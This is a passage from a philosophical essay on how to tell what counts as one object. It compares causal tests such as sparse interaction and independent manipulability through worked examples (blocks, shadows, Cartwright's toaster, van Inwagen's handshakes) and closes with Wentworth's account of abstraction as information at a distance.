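where x is its position, m its mass and c the strength of the friction. Moving the block changes x and leaves m and c alone, whereas waxing its underside changes c and drilling holes in it changes m. The independent causal mechanisms principle is about changes of rule, but these would make a poor test of objecthood. We can drill holes in the left half of a block without changing the mass of the right half, so the two halves would count as separate objects. Similarly, a mechanic can grease the wheels of one railway carriage without touching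 the carriage coupled to it, but can't roll either away by itself.

Whether a quantity belongs to the state or the rule is partly a modelling choice. Treating the mass of a wooden block as fixed is convenient, but the mass of a cup that people keep filling and emptying is better treated as part of its state.

The definition says nothing about what happens after time t, so a later collision doesn't count against either block, provided the hand itself acted on only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry by the philosopher James Woodward, lists four conditions for an intervention on one variable, X, that is meant to show whether X affects another variable, Y:

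- It must take over complete control of X.
- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as a hand would if its sleeve dragged the blue block along while lifting the red one.
- Nothing that brings the intervention about may affect Y by such a route. Someone who grabs the red block whenever the table gets a jolt breaks this condition, because the jolt also moves the blue block.
- Y's other causes must stay as they were.

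None of these conditions depends on whether X affects Y, so we can check that a hand touches only the red block before we know whether the block will hit anything. An ordinary shove doesn't fully control the block's motion, because it adds to the motion the block already had. Such a soft intervention is enough for our purposes as long as it acts on only one block.

The result also depends on how long a "time t" lasts. A push on one end of a ten-centimetre wooden block travels at the speed of sound in wood and reaches the other end in about 25 millionths of a second. Until then, only the pushed end has moved. A red block sliding at a metre per second towards a blue one two centimetres away takes 20 thousandths of a second to reach it. A thousandth of a second after the push, both ends of the red block have moved and the blue block is still at rest, as we want.

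When the blocks are touching, pushing the red block towards the blue one moves both almost at once, but pulling it away moves only the red one. The blocks still count as two because the test requires only one intervention that moves one block without the other. The ends of a single block don't count as two objects because no push or pull will separate them.

### Two blocks, or a sum and a difference

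Sparse interaction sometimes can't choose between two descriptions of a scene, and independent manipulability can. Put two equal blocks on an oiled track with their centres at 2 and 5, far enough apart not to touch. They obey

m x₁″ = −c x₁′

m x₂″ = −c x₂′

so neither position affects the other. Now describe the same blocks by the sum of their positions, s = x₁ + x₂, and the difference, d = x₁ − x₂, which start at 7 and −3. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

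m s″ = −c s′

m d″ = −c d′

These have the same form. Someone who only watched the blocks slide, looking for variables that don't affect each other, would have as much reason to choose the sum and difference as the positions. Statistics may not help either, because if the starting positions vary independently along bell curves of equal width, the sum and difference are also independent.

Moving one block breaks the tie.

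| Intervention | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 5 | 7 | −3 |
| Move the first block to 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| Raise the sum by 1 and keep the difference | 2.5 | 5.5 | 8 | −3 |

Pushing the first block changes only that block's position, but it changes both the sum and the difference of the two positions. To change the sum alone, someone has to move both blocks by the same amount.

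Schölkopf and colleagues note that we can read a system's causal structure off its differential equations by checking which variables determine the future of which others. Here the answer depends on which pair of variables we use to write the equations. They add that the method works only if the equations describe the real physical mechanisms and don't merely fit the motion. Replying that oil drags on blocks and not on sums would assume we already know that the blocks are the things in the scene.

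Changes to the physics can also break the tie, though not always in favour of the blocks. Suppose the second block weighs twice as much as the first and meets the same friction, so that its speed dies away half as fast. With c and the first block's mass both equal to 1, the equation for the sum becomes

s″ = −0.75 s′ − 0.25 d′

and the difference now affects the sum. (If friction increased in proportion to mass, the tie would survive.) Dry friction has the same effect even when the blocks are equal, because it resists a sliding block with the same force at any speed. A wall at the end of the track also favours the blocks. When the first block bounces off it, only that block's velocity changes, but the velocities of the sum and difference both do.

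Contact between the two blocks has the opposite effect. Like the pucks on ice, equal blocks swap velocities when they collide without losing energy. This leaves the velocity of the sum unchanged and reverses that of the difference, so the sum and difference don't affect each other even during the collision, whereas the blocks' positions do. If two equal blocks can meet only each other, sparse interaction therefore favours the sum and difference, and it takes an outside push to favour the blocks.

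Whether the test picks out the individual blocks depends on the kind of push. Imagine that the blocks sit in a frame with two controls: a slider that moves both together, changing only the sum of their positions, and a screw that spreads them apart evenly, changing only the difference. To move the first block by itself, a person would have to use both controls at once. If they could move the blocks only with these controls, the test would pick out the sum and difference as the separate things.

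In theory, any variable can have its own control. The computer scientist Judea Pearl allows a hard intervention on any variable, without asking how anyone would carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "setting" intervention. Such an intervention can set the sum to 8 as easily as it can set a position to 3, so the test needs a list of available interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues make a similar point about causal models in general, which are arguably incomplete until someone specifies the possible interventions on them.

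The manipulability test picks out blocks rather than sums because a hand acts on what it touches, and one hand usually touches one block. The test therefore depends on the same fact about contact as sparse interaction does, applied to the hand instead of to a second block. It also requires the hand to stay outside the model. Pearl remarks that if we model the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear." If we model the hand along with the table, its pushes become ordinary interactions between things.

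### Shadows, reflections and stacks

Suppose a lamp hangs a metre above the table and a narrow block stands ten centimetres tall. If R and L are the horizontal positions of the block and the lamp in centimetres, the tip of the block's shadow falls at

S = R + (R − L)/9

With the lamp at 0 and the block at 45, the shadow's tip is at 50. To move the tip to 60, we can slide the block 9 centimetres further out, or move the lamp 90 centimetres the other way, which also moves every other shadow on the table. We could also put an obstacle in the beam or tilt the table, but we would still be moving something other than the shadow. The shadow fails the test because it has no intervention of its own.

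On a strict reading, the block would also fail the definition, because moving it changes the state of another group, the shadow, within a few billionths of a second. But while the block and the lamp fix where the shadow falls, the shadow has no influence on where they go next. A sensible amendment is to leave out any variable that the others fix at the same moment and that makes no difference to what they do afterwards. The shadow is then no longer a candidate, and the block passes.

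The position of each half of a block also determines the position of the other, but because this dependence runs both ways, neither half is a by-product of the other and the two belong in one group.

Reflections behave like shadows. The image of a block in a flat mirror appears as far behind the glass as the block is in front of it. Moving the mirror back by one centimetre moves the image back by two, along with the images of everything else in the room.

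If we used setting interventions, we would miss all this, because we could write S := 60 and leave the block and the lamp alone. The encyclopedia entry shows how permissive they are with a variable for whether an animal is a kitten or a lizard. We can write an equation in which changing this variable changes whether the animal is warm-blooded, although we have no coherent idea of what turning a kitten into a lizard would involve. The entry contrasts setting with a stricter notion, under which an intervention counts as possible only if we can use well-grounded theory to describe it coherently and work out what would follow. Optics has no such description of a shadow that moves while the lamp, the block and the table stay put and nothing else enters the beam.

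A stack of blocks poses the opposite difficulty, because its members are plainly objects and yet some of them can't move alone. If the bottom block rose a centimetre while the next one stayed in place, the two would overlap. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) describes a demanding standard of independence, in which each effect in a system can take any value in its range whatever values the others take. The positions of solid objects never meet that standard, but the forbidden combinations are often only a small share of the total. For two ten-centimetre square blocks lined up with the edges of a table one metre square, about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of positions would make them overlap. Raising only the bottom block of a stack would require one of these forbidden combinations.

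The definition at the start of this section requires much less, only one new value at one time. A quick enough jerk can pull the bottom block out sideways, as in the tablecloth trick, and a hundredth of a second after losing their support the blocks above have fallen only half a millimetre. Another way is to take the blocks off one at a time from the top, after which the bottom one moves freely. Each block can therefore reach a state in which it moves alone, through a series of moves that each shift one block. No such series would exist if the blocks were glued together.

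### Cartwright's toaster

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright denies that the parts of a causal system can generally change separately. Her dispute with Daniel Hausman and Woodward grew out of their paper *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (1999). The causal Markov condition holds that once we know a variable's direct causes, the variable is statistically independent of everything it does not affect. For example, if we know where a red block and a blue block are now, how they are moving and what pushes they receive, learning where the red one goes next doesn't help us predict where the blue one goes. Hausman and Woodward argue that this condition is implicit in the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects, so anyone who gives up the condition must also give up that idea. Their argument relies on a principle they call modularity.

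Cartwright distinguishes two meanings of modularity. In the first, for each effect there is a possible alternative set of causal laws that differs only in the law for that effect. In the second, each effect has its own cause, which can move it to any value without affecting the other effects. She argues against the second, which comes close to requiring a separate means of manipulating each object.

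Cartwright's main example is a toaster. Heat expands a sensor until it closes a circuit, an electromagnet attracts a catch, the catch releases a lever, and the lever moves the rack that holds the toast. She says the lever's movement causes the rack's. But the rack is bolted to the lever, so as long as the toaster works as it should, nothing moves the rack except through the lever.

Cartwright reports Hausman's answer that a complete cause includes helpful background conditions and the absence of disturbances, and that two effects are unlikely to share all of these. The bolts could then be the rack's private cause. Cartwright replies that the bolts are part of what makes the machine a toaster of this design, rather than a cause operating inside it. The bolts are always in place in toasters that conform to the design, so there is no variation to experiment with. Disturbances don't help much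 either, because we need a way to move the effect to a chosen value, and disturbances often break the connection between the cause and the effect.

Pearl defends modularity by arguing that, without it, questions about what would have happened if one variable had been different are ambiguous. Cartwright replies that any set of rules that always gives a yes or no to such questions removes the ambiguity, and such rules don't have to assume modularity.

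She also denies that we need clean interventions to learn about causes. If an intervention affects the outcome by a second route, we can still find the effect we want, as long as we know the size of the second effect and subtract it. Medical researchers do something similar when they give the control group a placebo. They try to produce the same psychological effect in both groups rather than eliminate it. A robot with a clumsy gripper could work out that two blocks are separate, even if reaching for one always nudged the other, once it had learned how large the nudge was.

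Cartwright's toaster is a stronger objection to a general theory of causes than to the causal view of objects. On the causal view, a rack and lever that always move together are a single moving part, which is what most people would say about two pieces of metal bolted together. Defenders of a causal theory that requires a separate way to change each effect have to explain away Cartwright's judgement that the lever moves the rack. Defenders of the causal view of objects don't, because their view doesn't imply that every labelled part in a diagram of the toaster is a separate object.

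Cartwright also imagines a device that works only in a vacuum, sealed so that nobody can reach one part without disturbing all the others. This example is harder to accommodate, because two loose marbles in such a container would surely still be two objects, although nobody could move one alone. If they count as two because someone could move one in principle, then every bolted assembly and every block would also be several objects, since in principle someone could unbolt the rack from the lever or saw a block in half.

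Cartwright's reply about the bolts suggests a solution. She distinguishes the causes at work in a system from the facts that explain why the system has its laws. The definition makes the same distinction by requiring that the rules stay the same. Moving one marble doesn't change the rules for either marble, even if that marble is hard to reach. Unbolting the rack or sawing through the block changes the rules that tie the pieces together, so it doesn't show that the pieces were separate beforehand.

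The later exchange was mostly about whether the causal Markov condition follows from modularity. Cartwright's *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009), a commentary first published in 2002, treats them as distinct theses. Hausman and Woodward, in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), acknowledge that her comments exposed gaps in their argument and reconstruct its central part. In *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004), they add that violations of the condition would go against a widely shared expectation that correlations don't arise spontaneously.

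Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, objects that their premise says only that a relation is causal if it passes a certain kind of test, which is different from saying that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. She also calls the proof invalid. *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition* (2006) agrees that it is invalid and traces the problem partly to the way modularity refers to the independence of pairs of variables. This matters because variables can be independent in pairs and still depend on each other as a set. If we toss two fair coins and note whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but any two determine the third. The comment concludes that modularity could be reformulated to make the argument valid, but that this would probably add little to our understanding of why the causal Markov condition holds.

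The causal view of objects does not need this proof. It requires that some groups of variables in a scene have their own interventions, which we can check for cups and blocks by picking them up. This is compatible with Cartwright's claim that many causal systems lack such interventions.

### Who has to be able to make the change?

The available interventions might be those one particular agent can perform, those anyone could perform with any tools, or those possible in principle. If they include only what one agent can do, what counts as an object depends on that agent's strength. A wardrobe that an adult can push but a toddler cannot would be an object for the adult and part of the floor for the toddler. This may describe what each of them could learn by pushing, but the wardrobe is a separate object in both cases.

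Including everyone's tools removes most of this variation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a purely natural process also counts as an intervention if it has the right causal features, so a flood that rolls a boulder downstream is enough to show that the boulder is separate from the riverbed.

We can't move the Sun, and even if we could, it would be hard to do so without directly affecting other objects too. The encyclopedia entry discusses this problem for the Moon and the tides. Any process that moved the Moon by shifting some other massive body might also affect the tides directly, because that body would pull on the sea too. Similarly, anything massive enough to drag the Sun aside would disturb the planets directly, apart from any effect of the Sun's movement.

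Woodward's solution is to allow physically impossible interventions as long as well-established theory predicts what would happen if they occurred. Newton's theory does this for the Moon and equally well for the Sun. We can move the Sun a million kilometres to one side in the equations, keep the planets where they are, and calculate their new paths with the same laws. The Sun therefore counts as independently manipulable in principle.

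Cartwright complains that interventionist accounts withhold the concept of a cause from some situations merely because we can't apply our test there. The entry replies that these accounts are about what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone can carry it out.

A mountain is much easier to move than the Sun, but it fails the test because it is joined to the ground. Its weight is irrelevant. Mining companies can move a mountain a truckload at a time, but each truckload is an intervention on a piece of rock. To move the whole mountain a kilometre east and leave the ground beneath it in place, we would first have to decide where the mountain ends and then break the rock along that surface. This would change the rules that tie the mountain to the ground, just as sawing a block in half changes the rules that tie its halves together. A boulder resting on the slope passes the test,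 and the continental plate that carries the mountain a few centimetres a year comes closer to passing than the mountain does. People speak of mountains as things, so either the test disagrees with ordinary speech here or a mountain is a shape the ground has, like a wrinkle in a carpet.

The argument about the Sun depends on theory. The philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that we can call something a cause even when nobody can manipulate it, if the situation resembles one that people can manipulate. For example, nobody can move the continental plates that caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, but they resemble models that seismologists build and can manipulate. But according to the encyclopedia entry, a small model can look right and still leave out processes that matter at full scale, so the two situations have to resemble each other in their causes. By the same standard,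 we can't conclude that the Sun is separately movable just because it looks like a ball.

A learner without a theory of gravity can rely only on pushes it can make or watch. Schölkopf and colleagues recommend aiming for causal models that are useful for particular tasks, which is a reason for a robot to consider only feasible interventions. A robot that clears tables can treat a piano as part of the room and do its job just as well, but a removal firm needs to treat the piano as a separate object.

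## When do the two tests disagree about what counts as one object?

The two tests can disagree even about a cup that stands on a table all day. A hand can lift the cup and leave the table in place, so by independent manipulability they are two objects. But the cup's next position always depends on the table, because the cup would fall if the table dropped away. Sparse local interaction allows each object a few such neighbours, so a description of the scene in terms of cups and tables passes. A description in terms of half-cups nearly passes too, because cutting each cup in two adds only one neighbour to the count.

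To compare the tests on the same cases, we need a version of sparse interaction that applies to pairs. Let two things count as separate if, most of the time, neither one's next state depends on the other's present state. By this definition, the cup and the table are one object while the cup stands on the table, though nobody believes they are. The same thing happens in several harder cases.

### Six hard cases

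| Case | Sparse interaction | Independent manipulability | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two blocks glued face to face | One. Each block's motion depends on the other's at every moment. | One, unless a pull breaks the glue. | None below the glue's breaking point |
| A hammer gripped in a hand | One during the job, two over the whole day. | Two. When the fingers open, the hammer has not yet moved. | Timescale |
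| An upper arm and a forearm | One. The elbow transmits force all the time. | Two if bending the elbow counts, one if the forearm has to come away. | Range of interventions |
| The two halves of a slack rope | One. Each stretch holds on to the next. | Two if a short move counts, one if the halves have to part. | Range of interventions |
| The grains in a heap of dry sand | One while the heap lies still, because touching grains hold each other up. | Many. Tweezers can lift a grain off the top. | Force threshold |
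| The water in a glass | One. No boundary inside it is weaker than any other. | Many, with no fixed boundaries. A spoon can take away any part. | Force threshold |

Whether a hand and a hammer count as one object depends on how long we watch. Someone who hammers for ten minutes a day couples hand and hammer for less than 1 per cent of the day, so judging by what happens "at most moments" gives two objects over the day and one over the ten minutes. Very short times matter too, because a push takes time to travel along a wooden block or a rope. A sideways flick takes about a third of a second to reach the far end of a ten-metre rope that weighs 100 grams per metre and is under a tension of 100 newtons.

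Force matters because a strong enough pull can tear glued blocks apart. Under the definition, this isn't evidence of two objects, because breaking the glue changes the rules. But we can also include the bond in the model as a variable that is 1 while the glue holds and 0 once a pull exceeds its strength. Breaking the glue is then an ordinary change of state, and the blocks count as two objects. So do the halves of a plank, since a strong enough machine can snap it. To avoid this, we have to consider only interventions below a set force. Good wood glue on a face ten centimetres square can withstand the weight of several tonnes, far more than a hand can pull. The bonds between water molecules break and re-form so easily that any spoon can break them.

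Sand shows how much the choice of force limit matters. In damp sand, the water between two smooth grains half a millimetre across can pull them together with a force of up to about sixty times a grain's weight. An upward pull of ten times a grain's weight will lift single grains off a dry heap but may not move a damp one. The limit also matters for the hammer. If the fingers and palm each press on the handle with 100 newtons, and friction can resist half the pressing force on each side, sliding the hammer out takes a pull of 100 newtons. A weaker pull moves the hand and hammer together, although the person holding the hammer can separate them by letting go.

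Whether the arm counts as one object or two depends on which movements we accept as evidence. Imagine a model arm lying on ice, made of two uniform rods joined by a free hinge. A sharp sideways blow to the forearm, two-thirds of the way from the hinge to the tip, makes it swing about the hinge without pushing on the hinge, so the upper arm stays still for an instant. No blow can leave half of a rigid block at rest, because any movement of the block shifts or turns both halves. The arm is therefore two objects if one independent movement at one moment is enough, but one object if the forearm has to be free to go anywhere while the upper arm stays where it is.

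Husmann and Näger (2018), in *Physical Composition by Bonding*, prefer the stricter condition. They point out that the links of a chain have some play, so one link can move a little while its neighbours are at rest. They therefore require only that bound things have a limit beyond which moving one also moves the others. The rope meets this condition. If the ends of a ten-metre rope lie four metres apart, one end can move another six metres away before the other has to follow. The hand and the hammer don't meet it once the fingers open, nor do the grains of dry sand.

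This fits ordinary speech about arms and ropes better, but it makes the tests disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose a ball drifts about inside a sealed box on a space station. The ball and the box affect each other only when the ball hits a wall, so they are two objects by sparse interaction but one under the stricter condition, because neither can get far without the other. Husmann and Näger accept this, and count a ship moored to a bollard as bound to it in the same way. A limited set of tools can also make two things count as one. Two toy cars tuned to the same remote control don't interact, but someone who has only the remote control can't move one without the other.

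### A car, its door and a bolt

A car, its door and one of its wheel bolts all pass the test of independent manipulability. People can push the car out of a garage without moving the garage, swing the door while the rest of the car stays still, and turn the bolt with a spanner while the wheel stays still. The car and a bucket on the garage floor, taken together, also pass, because kicking the bucket changes the state of that pair and of nothing else.

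The definition of manipulability needs a condition that excludes groups that are too large. We might say that a group is one object only if no available intervention moves part of it and leaves the rest in place. This excludes the car grouped with the bucket, but it also excludes the car, since its door can open, and the door, since its handle can turn. Only rigid pieces remain. That list would suit a mechanic, but not a pedestrian, who needs to recognize an approaching car as one object.

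Sparse interaction gives a less drastic way to exclude the bucket. The door and the rest of the car affect each other throughout a drive, while the car and the bucket hardly ever do. We can therefore require that the parts of an object keep interacting and that the object as a whole can move without its surroundings. The car, the door and the bolt all meet this requirement, so we still can't use it to choose between them. Schölkopf and colleagues accept this, and note that objects can be represented at several levels of granularity.

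Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, explain why there should be more than one good answer. They treat objects as building blocks for a model of the world and leave aside what objects ultimately are. A building block is easier to reuse if it contains little information, which favours small pieces. But it should also have enough internal structure that one part helps to predict the rest, which allows an efficient description and favours larger pieces. They argue that this trade-off produces a Pareto front of valid divisions, where no division can improve in one respect without getting worse in the other.

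Their example is a picture of three balloons in front of a forest. If something hides part of a balloon, a viewer can guess what the hidden part looks like from the rest. If something hides a whole balloon, nothing in the forest suggests it is there, and the viewer's best guess is more trees. Predictability therefore drops at the balloon's boundary. Greff and colleagues expect their objects to capture information due to independent causes, but photographs alone may not reveal those causes, as with the fork and knife.

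The chain of four balls is a small example of the trade-off, with spring stiffness standing in for predictability. The springs have stiffness 100, 1 and 100, and cutting some, all or none of them gives eight ways to divide the chain. In a good division, even the weakest spring inside a piece is stiff, and even the stiffest spring between pieces is weak. We treat a single ball as unbreakable because it has no springs inside.

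| Division | Weakest spring inside a piece | Stiffest spring cut |
|---|---|---|
| The whole chain | 1 | None |
| Two pairs | 100 | 1 |
| Four separate balls | None | 100 |
| First ball, middle two, last ball | 1 | 100 |

The whole chain, the two pairs and the four separate balls are all on the front, because moving from one to another always improves one score and worsens the other. The other five divisions are no better than the two pairs on either score and worse on at least one, and the last division in the table is worse on both. If all three springs have stiffness 100, the two pairs are no longer on the front, and only the whole chain and the separate balls remain. Accepting several scales therefore doesn't mean accepting every way of dividing a scene.

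Valid divisions usually fit inside one another, as doors fit inside cars. Greff and colleagues mention a page of text as a rare exception, since we can divide it into lines or into sentences, and many sentences run over the end of a line. They think the choice between valid divisions should depend on the task. Someone moving a stack of chairs does best to treat the stack as one object, someone counting the chairs must treat each one separately, and someone repairing a chair may need to think about its legs. But the task is only a basis for choosing among valid divisions. No task makes dividing the chain into the first ball, the middle two and the last ball a good way to predict how it will move.

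### When do things make up a further thing?

So far, the problem has been which collections of matter behave as units. Philosophers also ask whether such a collection makes up an additional thing. Peter van Inwagen calls this the Special Composition Question in *When Are Objects Parts?* (1987). In practical terms, the question is what someone would have to do to several things to get them to compose something. By his definition, things compose an object if they are all parts of it, no two overlap, and every part of the object shares a part with at least one of them.

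An answer to the question of when composition occurs wouldn't explain what composition is. Van Inwagen compares this to knowing that a number has a reciprocal if it isn't 0, which isn't enough to know what a reciprocal is. He considers increasingly tight ways of joining things and gives a counterexample to each. He returned to the question in his book *Material Beings* (1990).

Contact is the loosest way to join things. Van Inwagen finds it clear that when two people shake hands, no new thing appears with both of them as parts, although piling up wooden blocks might seem to create a model cathedral. Anyone who disagrees about the handshake has to decide whether the same thing comes back when one person later touches the other's knee with an elbow.

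He then considers fastening. Two things are fastened if they are in contact and few, if any, of the ways of applying force to them would separate them without damage. A nut on a bolt is an example, because most pushes and pulls move them together. Van Inwagen's counterexample is two people whose fingers become paralysed during a handshake, so that nobody can pull them apart without injury. They are fastened, but he thinks no new object has come into existence.

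Things cohere if nobody can separate them, or even move them relative to each other, without breaking something. This covers the glued blocks. The counterexample is another handshake, with quick-setting glue on one of the hands. Things fuse if they merge without a discoverable boundary, as two very smooth pieces of pure metal can. Van Inwagen's counterexample is a surgeon who cuts one hand off each of two identical twins and joins their wrists so well that nobody can find where one twin ends and the other begins. Van Inwagen still counts only two people.

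Fastening is close to independent manipulability, but two things are fastened when only a few ways of applying force would separate them, while one such way is enough to make them independently manipulable. A suitable twist separates the nut and bolt, so they are independently manipulable and therefore two objects, but they are still fastened because most other forces leave them together. Van Inwagen admits that "only a few" is hard to define, since there are infinitely many ways to unscrew a nut, and by the usual mathematical way of comparing infinite sets, there are as many of them as there are ways of applying force altogether. He still thinks there is something to the idea, because there are fewer ways to remove a child-proof cap than an ordinary one. We could replace the count with the probability that a random push below some limit would separate the two things.

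The handshakes are less of a problem for the causal view than they seem, because two people with glued hands can each still bend a knee or turn their head without moving the other, and so count as two by independent manipulability. Two blocks glued across a whole face can't move independently. Van Inwagen's argument depends on treating these cases alike. In a passage from *Material Beings* that Husmann and Näger quote, he claims that any bond that can join two moderate-sized lifeless things can also join two people. Even if this is true, the bond leaves a person able to do most things independently, but it stops a block from moving independently, which is nearly all a block can do.

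In *Material Beings*, van Inwagen concludes that things compose something only if their activity constitutes a life. On this view, there are living organisms and partless particles but no cups or tables, only particles arranged like cups and tables. Husmann and Näger object that he relies on intuitions about his examples and gives no further argument. They agree that gluing two people together creates neither a third person nor a larger organism, but they think it creates a physical body with the two people as parts. They keep his criterion for organisms and add bonding as a second way for things to compose something.

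They define one thing as bound to another if the forces between them form a barrier in every direction that the first doesn't have enough energy to cross. An asteroid orbiting the Sun is bound to it, while a faster one that swings past and escapes isn't, although the Sun attracts both. A book lying on a laptop rises when someone lifts the laptop, but this doesn't show that the two are bound to each other, because the Earth's gravity keeps the book there.

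A mug on the ground is bound to the Earth by gravity, and the Earth is bound to the Sun. If an object had to include everything bound to it, the mug would be only a part of some much larger object. Husmann and Näger therefore use every possible threshold of binding energy. At each threshold, they ignore weaker bonds and count each complete group that remains connected as an object. In a cold world containing only two hydrogen molecules, lowering the threshold gives the following series.

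| Threshold, in kilojoules per mole | New objects |
|---|---|
| About 90 billion | Protons, made of quarks |
| 1,310 | Hydrogen atoms |
| 436 | Hydrogen molecules |
| Below 5 | The pair of molecules |

If we use stiffness instead of energy, the same procedure divides the chain of balls into four balls, then two pairs, then one chain. These are the three divisions on its Pareto front. Husmann and Näger insist that the objects found at a low threshold exist just as fully as the others. In their view, objects vary in robustness, which they measure by an object's weakest bond.

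The procedure handles scale well, but its answers depend on different factors from those of the independent manipulability test. Husmann and Näger take from van Inwagen the principle that if some things compose an object, then exact duplicates of them with the same relations to one another also compose an object, whatever their surroundings. Under that principle, if a pair of glued blocks is one object in a nursery, it is also one object in a sawmill. The manipulability test can give different answers in the two places because the sawmill has stronger machines. The test would satisfy the principle if it used the same list of forces everywhere, but then it would no longer describe what a particular person or robot can do.

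*Natural Objects* (2016) treats objecthood as a matter of degree, following David Lewis's view that some properties are more natural than others. The most natural objects are simples, which have no parts. Roughly, a collection makes up an object of a given degree of naturalness if its members are arranged in a way that appears in laws of nature of that degree. Atoms are very natural and tables are highly non-natural. Arbitrary collections are at the bottom of the scale and make no difference to anything.

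If objects can be more or less natural, van Inwagen's handshake example is much less of a problem. We can say that two people with glued hands make up an extremely unnatural object, which may be all his intuition requires. But this scale is of limited help in deciding which things in a kitchen count as single objects. It ranks tables far below atoms because of the laws in which their arrangements appear, even though a table can easily pass both causal tests.

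### The middle distance

A scene divides into particles if we count only the strongest bonds as connections, and becomes a single object if we count even the faintest influence. The computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *On the Origin of Objects* (1996) that objects exist in a "middle distance" between these extremes, partly engaged with their surroundings and partly separate from them. *The middle distance* (Keer, 2019) quotes his description of the world as having "an underlying flex or slop", which lets some parts move without much effect on others. For example, musicians can play loud jazz in Helsinki without disturbing Trappist monks in Montana, and a moth can fly away because it has to rearrange only a tiny fraction of the world's mass.

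Smith's examples are mostly about how one thing can represent another. In one, a computer stores a 32-bit word along with a six-bit code that records how many of the bits are ones. The code has to match the word when the computer stores them, and then stay the same even if a cosmic ray flips a bit in the word. If the code changed along with the word, or changed at random, it couldn't be used to detect the error. According to Keer, Smith thinks genuine representation needs a much richer pattern of moving in and out of causal contact, and that such patterns also help to mark off the two things as separate objects.

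He contrasts our world with two imaginary ones. The first consists entirely of interlocking gears that turn together without slipping. Nobody could turn one gear and leave another still, so by independent manipulability the whole world is a single object. In the second, particles drift through empty space and never interact. This world satisfies sparse interaction perfectly, but it contains no cups or hands because nothing holds particles together. A particle that never affects anything also can't be seen or pushed.

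The drifting particles show why sparsity can't be the only aim. A learning program that scored descriptions only by how few interactions they contained would give the best score to one in which nothing affects anything. That description would be wrong about every collision and every cup that someone picks up. A useful description has to leave out influences that make no practical difference and keep those that do, including the strong, constant ones that hold each cup together.

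## What information about an object reaches distant things?

Someone across the room from a cup can see where it is but can't tell how any particular atom in its handle is vibrating. If an object affects its surroundings only through its surface or through weak fields, most information about what happens inside it doesn't reach distant things. A short description of the object is then enough to predict its effects on them.

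John Wentworth, an AI alignment theorist, bases a general account of abstraction on this. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he proposes that a good high-level description of part of the world keeps the information relevant to things far away and discards the rest. An astronomer predicting the Sun's path can treat other stars as points, because only their total masses and the positions of their centres matter at that range. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the processor, because only the numbers they encode matter more than a few microns away.

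### Predicting and intervening

Let X stand for everything about an object, Y for everything far away, and Z for what lies between them. "Far away" can mean distant in space, distant in time, or many steps away in a causal graph. In the predictive version of the proposal, a summary f(X) is good enough if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

so that someone who knows the summary gains nothing for predicting Y by learning the rest of X. The in-between variables Z don't appear because we average over them.

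The interventional version requires that if two detailed states of the object, x and x*, have the same summary, setting the object to either one has the same effect on everything far away. This must hold even if someone also sets some of the distant variables. Wentworth's example is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. A traveller can plan the route through Los Angeles knowing only which highway they will arrive on and roughly when. Any route out of San Francisco that reaches that highway on time will do, whichever route they choose through Los Angeles.

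The predictive and interventional versions can require different summaries. If one lamp lights two blocks at opposite ends of a table, the red block's brightness helps predict the blue block's, so it belongs in the predictive summary. But painting the red block black leaves the blue one as bright as before, so the interventional summary can omit the red block's brightness. If nobody ever presses a fire-alarm button, its state never varies and so predicts nothing, but pressing it would affect everyone in the building, so only the interventional summary needs to include it.

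Chaos makes the interventional version hard to satisfy exactly. Moving one air molecule can eventually change where every other molecule in the room goes, so no short summary captures all the effects. Wentworth's *Pointing to a Flower* (2020) suggests treating these effects as noise, since nobody could predict them, though he admits this answer is hand-wavy. So in practice, the interventional version also has to be about average or typical effects.

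### Why most detail stays inside

If everything an object does to the outside world passes through its boundary, then the object (X), all the influences that cross the boundary (B) and the outside world (Y) form a chain, X → B → Y. Mutual information measures how many bits one variable reveals about another on average. The data processing inequality, a standard result, shows that it can't increase along such a chain, so the outside world can't reveal more about the object than the boundary does.

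The boundary of a solid is a tiny part of it. In a ten-centimetre cube whose atoms sit a quarter of a nanometre apart, only about one atom in 70 million is on the surface. That still leaves some 10¹⁸ surface atoms, so the small size of the boundary only partly explains why so little information about the cube reaches distant things. Strong bonds to the rest of the cube also keep the surface atoms from moving freely. Most of the remaining detail, such as the vibration of each surface atom, is lost among the random motions of the air.

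This argument relies on both properties that make an object a module. Weak coupling to the outside limits what information gets out, and strong coupling inside limits the ways the surface can move. Neither limit applies to an imaginary boundary through the middle of a glass of water.

### A rigid body in twelve numbers

A 250-gram cup contains nearly 10²⁵ atoms. Specifying where they all are takes three coordinates for each atom, or more than 10²⁵ numbers in total. If the cup is rigid and we know its shape, six numbers are enough.

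In a rigid body, three atoms that don't lie on one line have nine coordinates, but rigidity fixes the three distances between them, leaving six free numbers. Each further atom adds three coordinates, but its fixed distances from the first three atoms determine all three, apart from a choice between mirror images, which motion can't alter. So the total stays at six, however many atoms there are. Three of these numbers give the position of the body's centre of mass, and three give its orientation. Describing its motion takes six more, three for the velocity of the centre of mass and three for the rate and axis of rotation.

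These twelve numbers also determine how the body will move next, given the outside forces on it. By Newton's third law, the forces between any two atoms in the body are equal and opposite, so they cancel when we add up the forces on the whole. Since those forces act along the line between the two atoms, their turning effects cancel too. That leaves

m v′ = F

(Iω)′ = τ

where v is the velocity of the centre of mass, ω the rotation, F the total outside force and τ its total turning effect about the centre of mass. The constants are the mass m and the moments of inertia in I, which measure how hard the body is to turn about each axis. If we choose the axes to suit the body, three moments are enough, so a cup tumbling through empty space needs twelve changing numbers and four constants. Predicting what happens when it hits the floor also requires its shape and how its surface slides and bounces,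 and the shape may take many numbers to describe. But it stays the same from one moment to the next unless the cup breaks.

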